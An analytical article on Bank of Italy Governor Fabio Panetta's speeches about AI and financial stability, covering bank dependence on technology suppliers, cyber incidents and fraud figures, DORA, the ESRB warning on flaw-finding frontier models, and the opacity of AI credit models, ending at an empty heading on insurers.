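# Fabio Panetta on AI risks to financial stability and the banking system

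## Panetta's office and his general view of AI

Fabio Panetta is an Italian economist who has been Governor of the Bank of Italy (Banca d'Italia), the country's central bank, since November 2023. As governor, he sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. From 2020 to 2023 he was a member of the six-member Executive Board, which runs the ECB day to day, and led the ECB's work on a digital euro. Since 2025 he has spoken regularly about artificial intelligence, mostly about how it could help economic growth and partly about its risks to banks and markets.

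### What he supervises, and what a speech can do

The ECB directly supervises Italy's significant banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets, and Bank of Italy staff work in its supervisory teams. The Bank of Italy supervises the less significant banks. A separate authority, IVASS, supervises insurers, but the Bank's Senior Deputy Governor is by law also the president of IVASS. Panetta held both jobs in 2019.

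Banks on the ECB's side of this divide hold most of the assets. The five largest Italian groups held 68 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2025, according to Banca d'Italia's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026), the text of Panetta's main annual speech, given when the Bank publishes its Annual Report. The banks over which he has the most direct power are small, and he said in the same speech that small lenders lag behind large ones in technology spending, with some notable exceptions.

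A governor's speech cannot legally oblige a bank to change its cloud provider or hold more capital. The authorities need a regulation for that, such as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks and suppliers, or a formal supervisory decision, which the ECB makes for significant banks. The ECB's Governing Council formally adopts those decisions, and Panetta is one of its more than twenty members. A governor can use a speech to tell bank boards where supervisors are likely to look next and to make public commitments on behalf of the Bank of Italy. When Panetta disclosed in May 2026 that the Bank was in contact with the leading AI developers, The Next Web's *Bank of Italy says it is talking to the world's big AI firms* described the remark as a small one in a long address that nonetheless signalled a posture, which seems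 about right.

### The risks in plain terms

Financial stability is the ability of banks, insurers and markets to keep lending, paying and trading through a shock. The system has stayed stable if, for example, a large lender fails on a Friday and on Monday people can still pay by card and firms can still draw on their credit lines.

AI could weaken that ability in several ways. Suppose a mid-sized lender rents a loan-scoring model from a software firm, and the model runs on the servers of a big American cloud company. The lender now has a supplier dependence, meaning it relies on outside firms for software, cloud computing or AI models that it could not quickly replace. If the software firm triples its price, the lender pays, because switching models would take a year. Concentration risk is the danger that many institutions are hit at once because they rely on the same few suppliers. An outage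 at the cloud company might stop loan applications at two hundred banks on the same morning, including banks that don't use the software firm.

Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong, misused or poorly understood. For example, a model trained on data from years of low interest rates may underestimate the chance of default when rates rise, and the lender discovers the error when it loses money. Opacity is the difficulty of explaining why a model gave a particular answer. A model may reject a loan application for reasons that neither the loan officer nor an inspector can work out. Opacity makes a bad model harder to detect, though a transparent model can also be wrong.

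Herding means many institutions making the same decision at the same time, here because their models are alike or learn from the same data. If two hundred models all mark down restaurants in the same week, restaurants lose credit everywhere, some close, and the defaults appear to prove the models right. This can happen even when every supplier is running normally and every model is working as its designers intended.

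### What he has said, July 2025 to October 2026

- In July 2025 Panetta spoke about banks' reliance on technology suppliers and about fraud. The market press was listening for something else: investingLive's *ECB's Panetta* (2025), on his remarks of 11 July, is about interest rates and Europe's chance to attract foreign capital.
- On 21 February 2026, in *Trade and finance in a fragmented world* (2026), a speech in Venice, he named the AI boom, and the building of data centres in particular, as the main source of the previous year's global growth.
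- On 31 March 2026, in his *Address* (2026) to the Bank's shareholders, he described the Bank's own use of AI. It had begun to introduce digital agents, programs that can carry out complex tasks, to help produce supervisory rules and to support on-site inspections. He also said that it would need to recruit specialists in AI and cyber security.
- On 29 May 2026 the Concluding Remarks dealt with AI and productivity, with concentrated technology suppliers and with cyber risk. He spoke of new AI models that find flaws in IT systems with unprecedented speed, and named none. The Reuters journalist Valentina Za reported that supervisors' concerns had recently focused on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding flaws in software.
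- On 2 July 2026, in Rome, he spoke about AI agents and about finance for innovation.
- On 15 July 2026, in *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation* (2026), a speech to the Italian Banking Association, he presented AI as one of two opposing forces acting on the world economy, the other being the war in the Middle East. AI was raising investment, trade and share valuations and, through the valuations, household wealth and spending. That month he also warned about share prices.
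- On 21 September 2026, at a conference of the Ukrainian and Polish central banks, he discussed how central banks should adapt to AI.
- On 2 October 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, an Italian news agency, reported, he said that the transition would be painful if nobody managed it, and that public debate neglected the effect on jobs.

Panetta's financial warnings broadened over this period. In July 2025 they concerned the technology that banks buy and the fraud that comes with digital finance. By May 2026 they also covered attackers' use of AI, and by July 2026 they included share prices, which can hurt even an institution that uses no AI. Events probably drove this more than any change of theory, since the flaw-finding models had been in the news for only a few weeks when he mentioned them. He still raised his earlier concern about supplier concentration in the May speech.

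Financial risk is only one of the AI topics Panetta addresses. Two sections of the May speech treat AI as an economic force, one on work and the world economy and one on adoption by Italian firms. A third section, on technology and cyber risks, includes a few paragraphs on AI as a danger to banks. In October he named finance, geopolitics and sustainability as areas where people already discuss AI's effects.

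### The cost of being slow

Panetta sees AI mainly as an opportunity. He regards it as a general-purpose technology, one that changes how people produce, work and decide across the whole economy. In the Concluding Remarks, he argued that Italy could gain a great deal from AI without a frontier laboratory of its own, provided that its firms adopt it. Five large US firms hold around three quarters of the world's computing capacity, and Europe lags in building general-purpose models. But in earlier technological revolutions, he said, the greatest gains often went to those who applied the new technology rather than those who originated it.

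Panetta said AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to Italian labour productivity growth if adoption is slow, and more than one point if it is fast and broad. The figures come from a paper on the Italian production network that was still forthcoming in the Bank's series when he spoke. Output per hour in Italy's non-financial private sector has grown by only 6 per cent since the turn of the century, or a little under a quarter of a per cent a year. The slow scenario would roughly double that pace, and the fast one would multiply it by about five.

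The gap matters because Italy's working-age population is shrinking. In the Concluding Remarks of May 2025, Panetta had estimated that GDP would fall by 11 per cent between 2024 and 2040 if productivity did not grow and employment rates stayed the same. Compounded over those sixteen years, slow adoption at 0.2 points a year would add about 3 per cent, and fast adoption at one point a year about 17 per cent. On this rough arithmetic, the economy in 2040 would be some 8 per cent smaller than in 2024 with slow adoption and about 4 per cent larger with fast adoption. If the gains started in 2026 instead of 2024, fast adoption would still leave it around 2 per cent larger, which fits Panetta's statement that the most favourable scenario could more than offset the demographic decline.

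Italy looks closer to the slow scenario than the fast one. In the Bank's survey from early 2026, 30 per cent of firms used AI, but only about 5 per cent used it intensively, and most firms with generative AI used it to produce text. Eurostat's 2025 figure for Italy, which covers firms with ten or more employees, is lower, at 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the EU and 26 per cent in Germany. Panetta compared the situation to the 1990s, when Italian firms were late to adopt information technology and productivity suffered for decades.

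He attributed the delay partly to cost and skills, especially in small firms, and partly to incentives. AI benefits a firm more when its suppliers and customers use it too, but each firm decides on its own expected return and ignores the benefit to the others. Scattered demand also discourages specialised providers from setting up. He therefore argued for public action, which he did not think needed large sums. He wanted stable funding for centres that help firms find suitable tools, more venture capital, and early state purchases of advanced applications so that others face less risk.

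On 2 July 2026, Panetta extended the argument to finance in *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development*, which opened a conference that the Bank held with the European Investment Bank. He pointed to two recent developments that should lower the cost of adoption. The first is models designed for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with a high degree of autonomy and can interact with one another. The second is portable devices with computing power that required specialised infrastructure a few years earlier. But most of the investment that firms need to make is in research, software, data, skills and organisation. Outsiders find such investment hard to assess, and its returns are uncertain and may take years to arrive, so it needs patient finance and risk capital. Panetta also called for support for exposed workers and for benefits that reach beyond a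 few firms, sectors or regions.

He gave no warning about financial stability on that occasion, even though he was describing autonomous software to an audience interested in finance. In May he had called for households to put more of their savings into shares and had also described earlier signs of over-optimism in parts of the market. The two positions are compatible, since long-term capital for young Italian firms differs from expensive shares in American technology companies, but more equity investment does leave savers more exposed if valuations fall.

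### The Kyiv speech on central banks

Panetta's speech of 21 September 2026, *La sfida dell'innovazione* (2026) ("The challenge of innovation"), was mainly about monetary policy. It is datelined Kyiv, but the hosts held the conference online because of security risks, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian news report *Андрій Пишний* (2026). Panetta distinguishes two effects of AI on a central bank's work, according to the Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor agency dispatch *Panetta*. AI can improve the bank's own tools by extracting information from large unstructured datasets and finding patterns that traditional methods miss, which should improve forecasts. More fundamentally, it changes the economy that the bank is trying to understand, because it affects both demand and supply, on very different time horizons.

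Building a data centre adds to spending immediately, but the productivity gains it makes possible may come years later, so prices could rise before supply catches up. La Repubblica's *Panetta sulle sfide dell'IA* includes this risk in its headline, which describes AI as good for GDP and productivity but possibly inflationary. Countries will also gain at different speeds. According to a second Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor dispatch, Panetta explained that these differences would affect trade, capital flows and relative prices, and that exchange rates could become more volatile during the transition. He did not claim to know which way they would move.

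Panetta advised central banks to give more weight to actual demand, activity and inflation when setting policy, because they can observe these. Economists can only estimate the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, and rapid structural change makes the estimates worse. He linked this advice to credibility, which he thought now depends on a central bank's ability to understand deep economic change as well as on price stability and independence. Borsa Italiana's *Panetta*, whose headline urges central banks not to stand and watch, reports that he also mentioned supervisory tools alongside economic models.

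### Which risks he covers

The financial risks that Panetta discussed most in the Concluding Remarks were supplier dependence, concentration risk and cyber incidents, and he supported these points with incident figures and supervisors' findings. He mentioned scams only briefly, as a danger to customers who are less used to digital services.

Panetta says much less about model risk. He has expressed caution about credit models, but in his May speech he mentions credit assessment only as one of the things that digital technology can improve. He does not mention opacity or herding in that speech, in his March address to shareholders or in his July remarks on finance for innovation.

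## Technology suppliers, cyberattacks and fraud

In his July 2025 speech to the Italian Banking Association in Milan, *Finance and innovation for the future of the economy*, Panetta (2025) said that small banks need outside technology to keep up, but warned that buying it can leave them dependent on the seller.

### From fixed costs to dependence

Panetta called outsourcing a gateway to innovation for smaller banks because they have fewer assets over which to spread fixed costs. Suppose a fraud-detection system costs €10 million a year to build and run, whatever the size of the bank. That is 0.01 per cent of assets for a bank with €100 billion, but 1 per cent for a bank with €1 billion, which is roughly what a healthy bank of that size earns in a year. The small bank therefore rents a system instead of building one. Large banks also outsource, but they combine it with their own research and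 development, so they keep staff who understand what they have bought.

Panetta said that outsourcing can lead to dependency over time but did not describe how. The usual explanation is that switching gets harder each year as the bank's data end up in the supplier's format, the people who ran the old system leave, and the bank builds other software around the supplier's.

Panetta supported the early steps of his argument with survey findings. Small banks spend less on technology than larger banks, even relative to their total assets. If every bank bought the same system, small banks would spend a larger share of their assets on it, so the finding suggests that many of them are going without. Panetta gave no figure for how often this lag leads to dependence on suppliers, or for how many small banks share a supplier.

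The IMF's *Technical Note on Cyber Risk Supervision and Oversight* (2026), part of a review of Italy's financial system, partly fills the gap. It reports that 250 less significant banks and non-bank firms, 64 per cent of the total, use cloud services, and that most of these rent finished software. Among insurers, 96 per cent use cloud services. These figures don't measure how much the firms' suppliers overlap, which is what matters for concentration risk. The most important step in Panetta's argument is therefore plausible but largely unmeasured. The IMF advised the Bank of Italy to start mapping such links and to assess how a supplier's failure would affect financial stability, both within one to two years.

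### How one failure could reach many banks

In the Concluding Remarks of May 2026, Panetta said that supply chains with several tiers, concentrated among a few providers, can turn a local disruption into a wide one. In a hypothetical case, eighty small banks rent payment software from one firm, which runs it in a cloud company's data centre. If the cloud company installs a faulty update and the software stops, all eighty banks are affected, though none has a contract with the cloud company and some may not know that they depend on it.

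If an outage at a software provider stops a bank's payments, a factory that banks there can't pay its wages or its suppliers. Those suppliers bank elsewhere, so the disruption also affects lenders that never used the software. Moving to another provider takes months. An outage that ends by evening disrupts a single day, but if it lasts a week, some depositors will have moved their money, and a solvent bank might run short of cash.

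This example could happen without AI, but an AI model would add another tier of suppliers if the software firm sent its queries to an outside developer. Italy has a body for such a crisis, CODISE, which the Bank of Italy chairs and which coordinates the response of the main financial firms. The IMF notes that CODISE has dealt with major operational incidents in recent years, and that a sharp rise in such incidents in 2024 highlighted the risk of relying on suppliers.

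### What the incident counts cover

Panetta said in July 2025 that operational and cyber incidents were becoming more frequent and more severe. He cited *Framework segnaletico di Vigilanza degli incidenti operativi o di sicurezza* (Cusmano, Cappa and colleagues, 2025), the Bank of Italy's analysis of the incidents that firms had reported for 2024. In the Concluding Remarks, he said that technology incidents at banks were 80 per cent more numerous in 2023–25 than in the previous three years, and that the cyber incidents among them had doubled, though without significant losses. A note explains that the figures also include payment and electronic-money institutions.

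Many of these incidents involve no attacker. According to Banca d'Italia (2024), the reporting system covers ordinary malfunctions as well as malicious activity, and only malicious events count as cyber incidents. If cyber incidents doubled while the total rose by 80 per cent, malfunctions must also have risen a great deal. These figures fit the argument about complicated supply chains at least as well as they fit an explanation based on hacking.

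The number of serious attacks is small. Angelini (2024), a senior colleague of Panetta's who now heads the insurance supervisor IVASS, counted 30 reports in 2023, up from 13 in 2022. The attackers most often tried to make online services unavailable, and some appeared to have links to governments outside Europe. The IMF reports 35 major attacks in 2024. If the two counts belong to one series, as seems likely, most of the increase since 2022 came in 2023, and growth then slowed to 17 per cent. The growth rate depends on the source, however. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, which keeps its own count, recorded a rise in the financial sector from 81 incidents in 2023 to 178 in 2024.

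Three of the 35 attacks in 2024 caused estimated losses of more than €2 million each, which is serious for a small firm but negligible for the financial system. New reporting rules under DORA took effect in 2025 and may account for part of any change in the figures since then. None of these counts separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

### Fraud and AI-made identities

Panetta's only figure on criminals' use of AI is the number of accounts opened online with AI-made identities. It comes from CERTFin, the Italian financial sector's computer emergency response team, in which banks and public authorities cooperate. CERTFin recorded no such accounts in 2023 and around 250 in 2024, out of 500,000 new accounts, or about one in 2,000.

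The figure shows that criminals have succeeded in opening accounts with the technique. It is a poor guide to the trend, because banks can only report the fakes they discover, and the zero for 2023 may partly reflect how hard they were looking. It also does not measure losses, since a criminal may want such an account mainly to receive money stolen elsewhere. According to the IMF, CERTFin also received reports of about 7,700 fraudulent account numbers during 2024, 230 per cent more than in 2023. Even if all 250 AI-made accounts were among them, they would make up about 3 per cent of the total.

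CERTFin's wider data suggest that deception of real customers is the larger problem. Trinchera (2025) reported in *Sicurezza e Frodi in Banca* that the value of attempted fraud more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Banks blocked about three quarters of anomalous transactions and recovered a further 4 or 5 per cent. The legitimate customer made the payment in 82 per cent of completed frauds, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. About 99 per cent of frauds passed strong customer authentication, the identity check that EU law requires for most electronic payments.

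Identity checks are little help when a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money. AI could matter a lot in this kind of fraud, since a cloned voice or a fluent message makes deception easier. But Trinchera sorted the cases by channel and technique, with no category for AI, so AI's contribution to the increase is unknown.

According to the IMF, payment fraud cost €246 million in 2024, only around 0.003 per cent of the value of transactions and broadly in line with the EU average. However, losses on credit transfers doubled that year. Ardizzi, Figoli and colleagues (2026), at the Bank of Italy, have since updated the data from payment providers' half-yearly reports. Using the update, the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported 457,000 fraudulent card transactions in the second half of 2025, with much higher average losses on bank transfers.

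The Bank of Italy received about 750 complaints about fraud in 2025, only 2 per cent more than in 2024, but fraud disputes before the banking ombudsman rose by 21 per cent and made up 37 per cent of its cases, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. CERTFin's latest report also finds growing volumes of fraud, according to an ABIEventi conference programme (2026). Fraud is a serious problem for customers, but at current levels it poses little risk to the stability of banks.

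### Weak controls and DORA

The supervisory findings in Panetta's July 2025 speech are less dramatic than deepfakes but probably more important. Inspectors had found boards that were barely involved, incomplete inventories of IT systems and insufficient controls on access to sensitive data. An incomplete inventory is dangerous because a bank can't repair a system it doesn't know it has. Panetta called the shortcomings widespread but didn't say what share of banks had each one. The evidence base is fairly large, though. The IMF counts around 196 on-site cybersecurity examinations at less significant banks over three years.

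Panetta said that around 40 per cent of banks expected to comply fully with DORA only from September 2025, although the regulation had applied since January. According to a note to the speech, the figure covers only the less significant banks and comes from their own assessments. It is good evidence that many small banks knew they were late, but it doesn't distinguish a bank that lacked one document from one that had hardly started, or show which banks met the September date. Self-assessments also tend to be too favourable. The IMF has since advised the Bank of Italy to supplement its monitoring of smaller firms with independent audits and tests.

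DORA has five parts, which Banca d'Italia (2025) calls pillars. In practice a bank has to:

- manage its technology risks, with the board accountable for them;
- report serious incidents to its supervisor;
- test its defences, which for some firms includes hiring testers to imitate real attackers;
- keep a register of its technology contracts, and have an exit plan for suppliers that support critical functions;
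- put proper arrangements in place if it shares information about threats with other firms.

The regulation also allows the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, to designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. Their first list, from November 2025, has nineteen firms. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, the data vendor Bloomberg, and several telecoms companies, data-centre operators and consultancies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that rents an AI model through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud is therefore using an overseen supplier, but the oversight does not automatically extend to the company that built the model. The overseers can inspect a critical supplier and issue recommendations, but they can't compel it to redesign a product. As a last resort, supervisors can require banks to stop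 using the product.

### The contacts with AI developers in May 2026

Panetta had worked on cyber defence well before AI models could find software flaws on their own. At the ECB he chaired the Euro Cyber Resilience Board, a forum for central banks and the operators of payment and market systems, and in February 2020 he introduced its scheme for sharing intelligence about threats. His proposals in May 2026 also relied on bringing the parties together early.

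Panetta said in the Concluding Remarks that the Bank was in contact with AI developers so that it could implement new models properly once they became publicly accessible, and thereby protect its own systems and those of Italian financial firms. The Bank had also just opened a discussion with national authorities, financial firms and their IT suppliers. Panetta observed that models able to find flaws quickly would help defenders repair them, but that criminals could exploit the same ability more effectively where a bank's safeguards were poor.

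Za's Reuters article *Bank of Italy talking to AI firms over security risks for banks* reported that the Bank had established contacts with companies "such as Anthropic", and linked the talks to Mythos. Panetta mentions neither Anthropic nor Mythos in his speech, though the connection is reasonable given supervisors' worries about that model. The Next Web interpreted the talks with lenders as being about using AI, but Panetta mentions them in a passage on protecting IT systems and encourages AI adoption elsewhere in the speech.

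He also said that banks remain responsible for their systems when they use outside providers, and that the providers have similar responsibilities. He wanted bank boards to assign responsibilities, prepare plans and spend some of the banks' current profits on infrastructure and skilled people.

### The European and US responses

On 18 June 2026 Panetta chaired a meeting of Italy's macroprudential committee (Comitato per le politiche macroprudenziali), which brings together the financial supervisors and the Treasury. According to the minutes, *Verbale della riunione del 18 giugno 2026* (2026), the members expected advanced models to make cyberattacks more likely in the short run, with potentially significant effects on stability. They wanted firms to search promptly for their own weaknesses, including with AI models already widely available. This went further than Panetta's May speech, which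 concerned models still to be released.

A week later the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, adopted a formal warning. According to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" that month. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, had already said in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) that it expected some rethinking of security strategies.

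The ECB asked significant banks for action plans by 31 October 2026. Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, told the European Parliament on 2 July that over 85 per cent of ECB-supervised banks use AI tools. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bce*, she argued, like Panetta, that high profits gave banks room to invest in their defences.

The US Treasury focused on AI adoption. Ten days before the Concluding Remarks, it held a roundtable with banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators. According to the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), participants asked for rules that were not too prescriptive and complained of regulatory uncertainty about AI tools for cybersecurity. Some wanted supervisors to treat effective use of AI as reducing a bank's risk. The regulator of national banks discussed its recent changes to guidance on model risk.

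Europe and the US shared concerns about fraud and about smaller institutions' access to AI. The ECB set banks a deadline for new plans, while participants at a roundtable in Washington wanted fewer obstacles to using AI tools. But the participants were only making requests, and the Treasury's summary of the roundtable does not mention Mythos, so it is weak evidence about the US response to that model.

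The Bank of Italy held a seminar on digital operational resilience and advanced AI models on 9 October, which it announced in *Seminario sulla resilienza operativa digitale e modelli avanzati di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). On 29 October, Panetta wrote in the introduction to an international report on payments that central banks would have to give technology, operational resilience and cybersecurity as much attention as financial markets, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported.

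### Are large suppliers and AI safer?

Panetta's own premises support a good argument for outsourcing. If a small bank can't afford to build modern software, it probably can't afford a first-rate security team either, whereas a large cloud company can spread that cost over thousands of customers. The inspectors' findings also support this argument, because the forgotten systems and loose access controls were in the banks themselves.

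Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred small banks run their own systems, and each loses five days a year to failures. Together they lose 500 days of service a year, but on an average day only one or two banks are down. If they all move to a supplier that fails on one day a year, the total drops to 100 days, which is much better for customers, but all hundred banks stop on the same day. For financial stability, the banks' own systems are safer if a day's outage at one bank does more than five times as much harm when all the others are down too.

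So both positions can be right, since one describes the typical bank and the other the worst case. Panetta asked small banks to manage their dependence on suppliers, not to bring their technology back in-house, which would revive the problem of fixed costs. The IMF's recommendation that supervised firms test their exit strategies in cyber stress tests is a practical way to do this, because it would show whether the plans work before firms need them.

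AI can also help defenders, since a bank or software company that uses it to find a flaw first can repair the flaw before anyone attacks. The ESRB accepted this in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), but expected attackers to gain more in the short to medium term and the defensive benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years.

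Its main reason was that the new models can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks. Software companies often get 90 days to prepare a repair before the flaw becomes public, and banks then have to test the repair to make sure it doesn't break something else. AI speeds up the attacker's work more than it speeds up this process, at least until banks and suppliers reorganise it.

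The ESRB also expected less well-equipped institutions to struggle, partly because the costs of defence are fixed. Panetta had made the same argument about innovation in July 2025. Small banks could rent AI defences, but they would then also depend on a handful of developers based mostly outside the EU. The ESRB therefore wanted institutions across the Union to have access to new models. It warned that arrangements favouring certain countries or types of institution would fragment the single market in finance.

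### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The US government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

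The week's outages offer little support for the fear of AI-driven attacks, and no single supplier brought down many banks. They don't support the case for large suppliers either. Microsoft is on the EU's list of critical suppliers, and JPMorgan has one of the largest technology budgets in banking, so scale and money evidently do not rule out failure. Five prominent outages are also far too few to compare large organisations with small ones.

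The National Security Agency's outage is the most relevant to AI. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The ESRB had warned in June that when too many critical flaws appear at once, an institution must either stay exposed or cut back its testing and risk breaking its own systems. This is a single case and the agency is not a bank, but the same mechanism would apply to banks.

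A faulty patch could also do more damage where banks share a supplier, because it could reach all of them at once. A small bank that rents its software usually leaves patching to the supplier, which may update all its customers on the same night. This arrangement also gets good patches to banks that would have been slow to install them.

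## Opaque and similar models in banks and insurers

Banks increasingly use technology they buy to help decide whom to lend to, so a fault in it can lead to bad loans as well as outages. In his July 2025 speech, Panetta said that large and small banks differed most in their use of AI for lending. Banks of every size already used it for compliance checks, fraud prevention and customer assistance, but mostly large banks used it to judge whether a borrower would repay.

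### From a scorecard to an AI model

A traditional credit score works much like a points system. Suppose a bank requires 100 points for a loan. A bakery gets 40 for low debt, 45 for never missing a payment and 5 for a trading history of only eighteen months. Its total is 90, so the bank turns it down. The loan officer can explain exactly why, because five years of history would have earned 25 points and the bakery would have passed. The bank's statisticians set the points by studying past loans, and in a simple scorecard each item counts the same regardless of the others.

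An AI model also learns from past loans, but it can use far more information, and the effect of one input can depend on others. The model might use the bakery's daily card takings and the dates on which the bakery pays for flour. A short history might then matter little if takings are steady and a lot if they swing. Because history no longer has a fixed number of points, the officer can't read the reason for a refusal off a table. Software can estimate which inputs mattered most in a particular case, but the result only approximates what the model did.

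The bank can also use the model to monitor the borrower after paying out the loan. A firm's annual accounts may take a year to reveal trouble, but its current account can show within weeks that it has started paying suppliers late.

### The benefits Panetta expects

Panetta said that the wider range of information improves banks' risk models and helps them detect worsening loans early. It can also help sound firms with short histories or fragmented information, such as the bakery, get credit.

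He cited a then-forthcoming Bank of Italy study by Branzoli, Rainone, Supino and Fuster for this second claim. Signorini (2025), then the Bank's Senior Deputy Governor, also cited it six days later in his speech *Artificial intelligence in finance*. Neither of them gave the number of firms, the period or the size of the effect, and the study does not appear to have been published since. Outsiders therefore can't check how many extra firms got loans, or how well those firms repaid.

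More is known about a related claim, that banks which use these technologies heavily do more to support dynamic firms. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Innovative companies, fintech banks lend more and better* reports a Bank of Italy study, which found that banks investing in fintech projects to evaluate customers lend more to innovative firms, and at lower rates, than other banks do. Their loans were not significantly more or less likely to deteriorate, which suggests that they were not lending laxly. But the result concerns firms that were already customers of the bank, so it is little evidence about young firms looking for a first loan. Banks that invest in technology may also be better at judging innovative firms for other reasons, such as the staff they hire.

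*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) examines a different benefit. A bank that has dealt with a firm for years knows things about it that rival banks don't, and can use this to charge more than it could in a competitive market. The paper matches data on Italian banks' AI investments with the national credit register. It finds that, in normal times, among firms with equally long bank relationships, those whose bank used AI were overcharged less.

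### How many institutions use AI

Signorini said that about three quarters of significant banks used AI and big data to assess creditworthiness, and that another 10 per cent had projects under development. Panetta's chart of what seem to be the same data, from a Bank of Italy survey for the end of 2024, separates AI from big data and large banks from small ones. The share of banks that use AI itself for credit may be lower than three quarters, because a bank can feed a large dataset into a fairly traditional model.

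The OECD ran a broader survey of the financial system with the Italian supervisors between March and May 2025, and 450 institutions replied, according to the OECD's *Strengthening the regulatory and supervisory framework and market practices*. The OECD's *AI in the Italian financial sector* reports that 39 per cent of respondents use AI in some form. The share is 70 per cent among insurers, 59 per cent among banks, near 30 per cent among asset managers and 10 per cent among pension funds.

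These figures count any use of AI, so the 59 per cent would include a bank with an AI help desk and an ordinary scorecard. The survey was part of a joint project of the OECD, the European Commission and the Bank of Italy. At the launch of the project's report, Scotti (2026), a Deputy Governor of the Bank, said in *From Analysis to Action* that much of the use was still in ancillary functions, internal processes and tools that support a human decision.

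Investment is growing faster than these levels suggest. Signorini said that Italian intermediaries' investment in AI projects had more than quadrupled in two years, led by generative AI.

### Testing over the economic cycle

Panetta praised these tools but said banks must not use them unquestioningly, because they can only be judged over a long period and across different phases of the economic cycle. He also asked banks for "profound awareness" to avoid distortions, especially in lending to households.

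A credit model can only learn from loans that have had time to fail. Suppose a bank has detailed account data from 2018 onwards. The only deep recession in those data is the pandemic of 2020, when the Italian state guaranteed loans and let borrowers postpone repayments. Many firms that would have failed in an ordinary recession survived. A model trained on this period might underestimate the danger of a collapse in sales. Loans with public guarantees still make up more than a fifth of bank lending to Italian firms, three times the share in the other main European countries, Panetta said in the Concluding Remarks of May 2026.

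Gambacorta and colleagues provide some evidence on this point, since their data run from one year before the outbreak of Covid-19 to one year after it. Borrowers benefited from their bank's use of AI in normal times but got no additional protection from it during the crisis, which is the kind of difference Panetta wanted banks to look for. I would not put much weight on this result, because the study covered 124 banks, of which nine used AI at the start and five more adopted it later. Two years is also short compared with the life of a business loan.

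Panetta did not address how long his condition would take to meet. Observing a model over a whole cycle would take a bank perhaps ten years, during which it would keep refusing sound bakeries. A reasonable compromise is to run the new model alongside the old score, use it to decide small loans first, and record the cases where the two disagree. The bank would learn something each year, and a mistake on a small loan would cost it little.

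### Unexplained decisions and the US approach

Tobias Adrian, a senior IMF official, thinks supervision is the harder problem. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports that at the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, he asked how supervisors could assess loan decisions by AI agents, which he called "a little bit black box".

His point is strong because a supervisor rarely knows the outcome when judging a model. If an inspector visits in 2026 and the loans fall due in 2031, most of the defaults have not happened yet. The inspector can read a scorecard and object that it gives too many points for rising house prices, but may have to wait for the losses to find the same fault in an opaque model. Good past results don't show that the model is sound, since they may come from years in which nearly everyone repaid.

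US regulators have moved in the opposite direction. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators amended their guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to test and control their models. The guidance now applies to traditional models and basic AI applications, but not to generative or agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, explained the change in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026).

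Bowman argued that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its intended purposes. She wanted them to concentrate on material financial risks, the ones that make banks fail, and not to keep small banks from adopting new technology. Her argument has considerable merit. A test designed for a model that outputs a probability of default doesn't transfer easily to one that drafts a credit memo, and a bank that must document every tool as if it were a capital model will probably adopt few of them. Delay also does harm, though it is harder to see than the harm from a failed model. Banks make bad loans that a better model would have flagged and refuse customers it would have approved.

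On a plain reading, a conventional machine-learning credit score could still count as a basic AI application and stay within the guidance. An AI agent that gathers documents, weighs them and approves a loan would fall outside it, which is the case that worried Adrian. Bowman expects other risk-management and governance practices to cover such tools, but whether they do will depend on how examiners apply them. She also chairs a committee of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries. The committee is preparing a report on sound practices for AI.

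Scotti said boards and senior management are responsible for AI risks and should extend their existing controls to cover them. She also wanted firms to report near misses. This seems particularly useful for credit models, because a bank that catches a faulty model before using it to lend has no loss to report, and other banks would otherwise never hear of the fault.

### The EU's rules on credit scoring

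Panetta said that Europe's AI regulation covers the distortions he was concerned about. It does for households, but it was not written to protect firms, which were the other half of his warning. The AI Act treats a system that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The bank and its supplier then have duties that include data quality, documentation and human oversight. A model that scores only firms is outside this category, although most of Panetta's examples of AI's benefits concerned firms.

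The Act also does not address whether a model will hold up in a recession. Scotti (2025), in *Un viaggio nel futuro del sistema finanziario* ("A journey to the future of the financial system"), said that it does not cover financial risks, and that any future prudential rules for AI would need to be flexible. A bank could therefore treat every applicant fairly, document everything and still lose a lot of money on a model based only on data from good years, a risk that ordinary banking supervision has to deal with.

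When Signorini spoke, most of the Act's requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The original date still applies only if that proposal did not become law in time.

### Insurers

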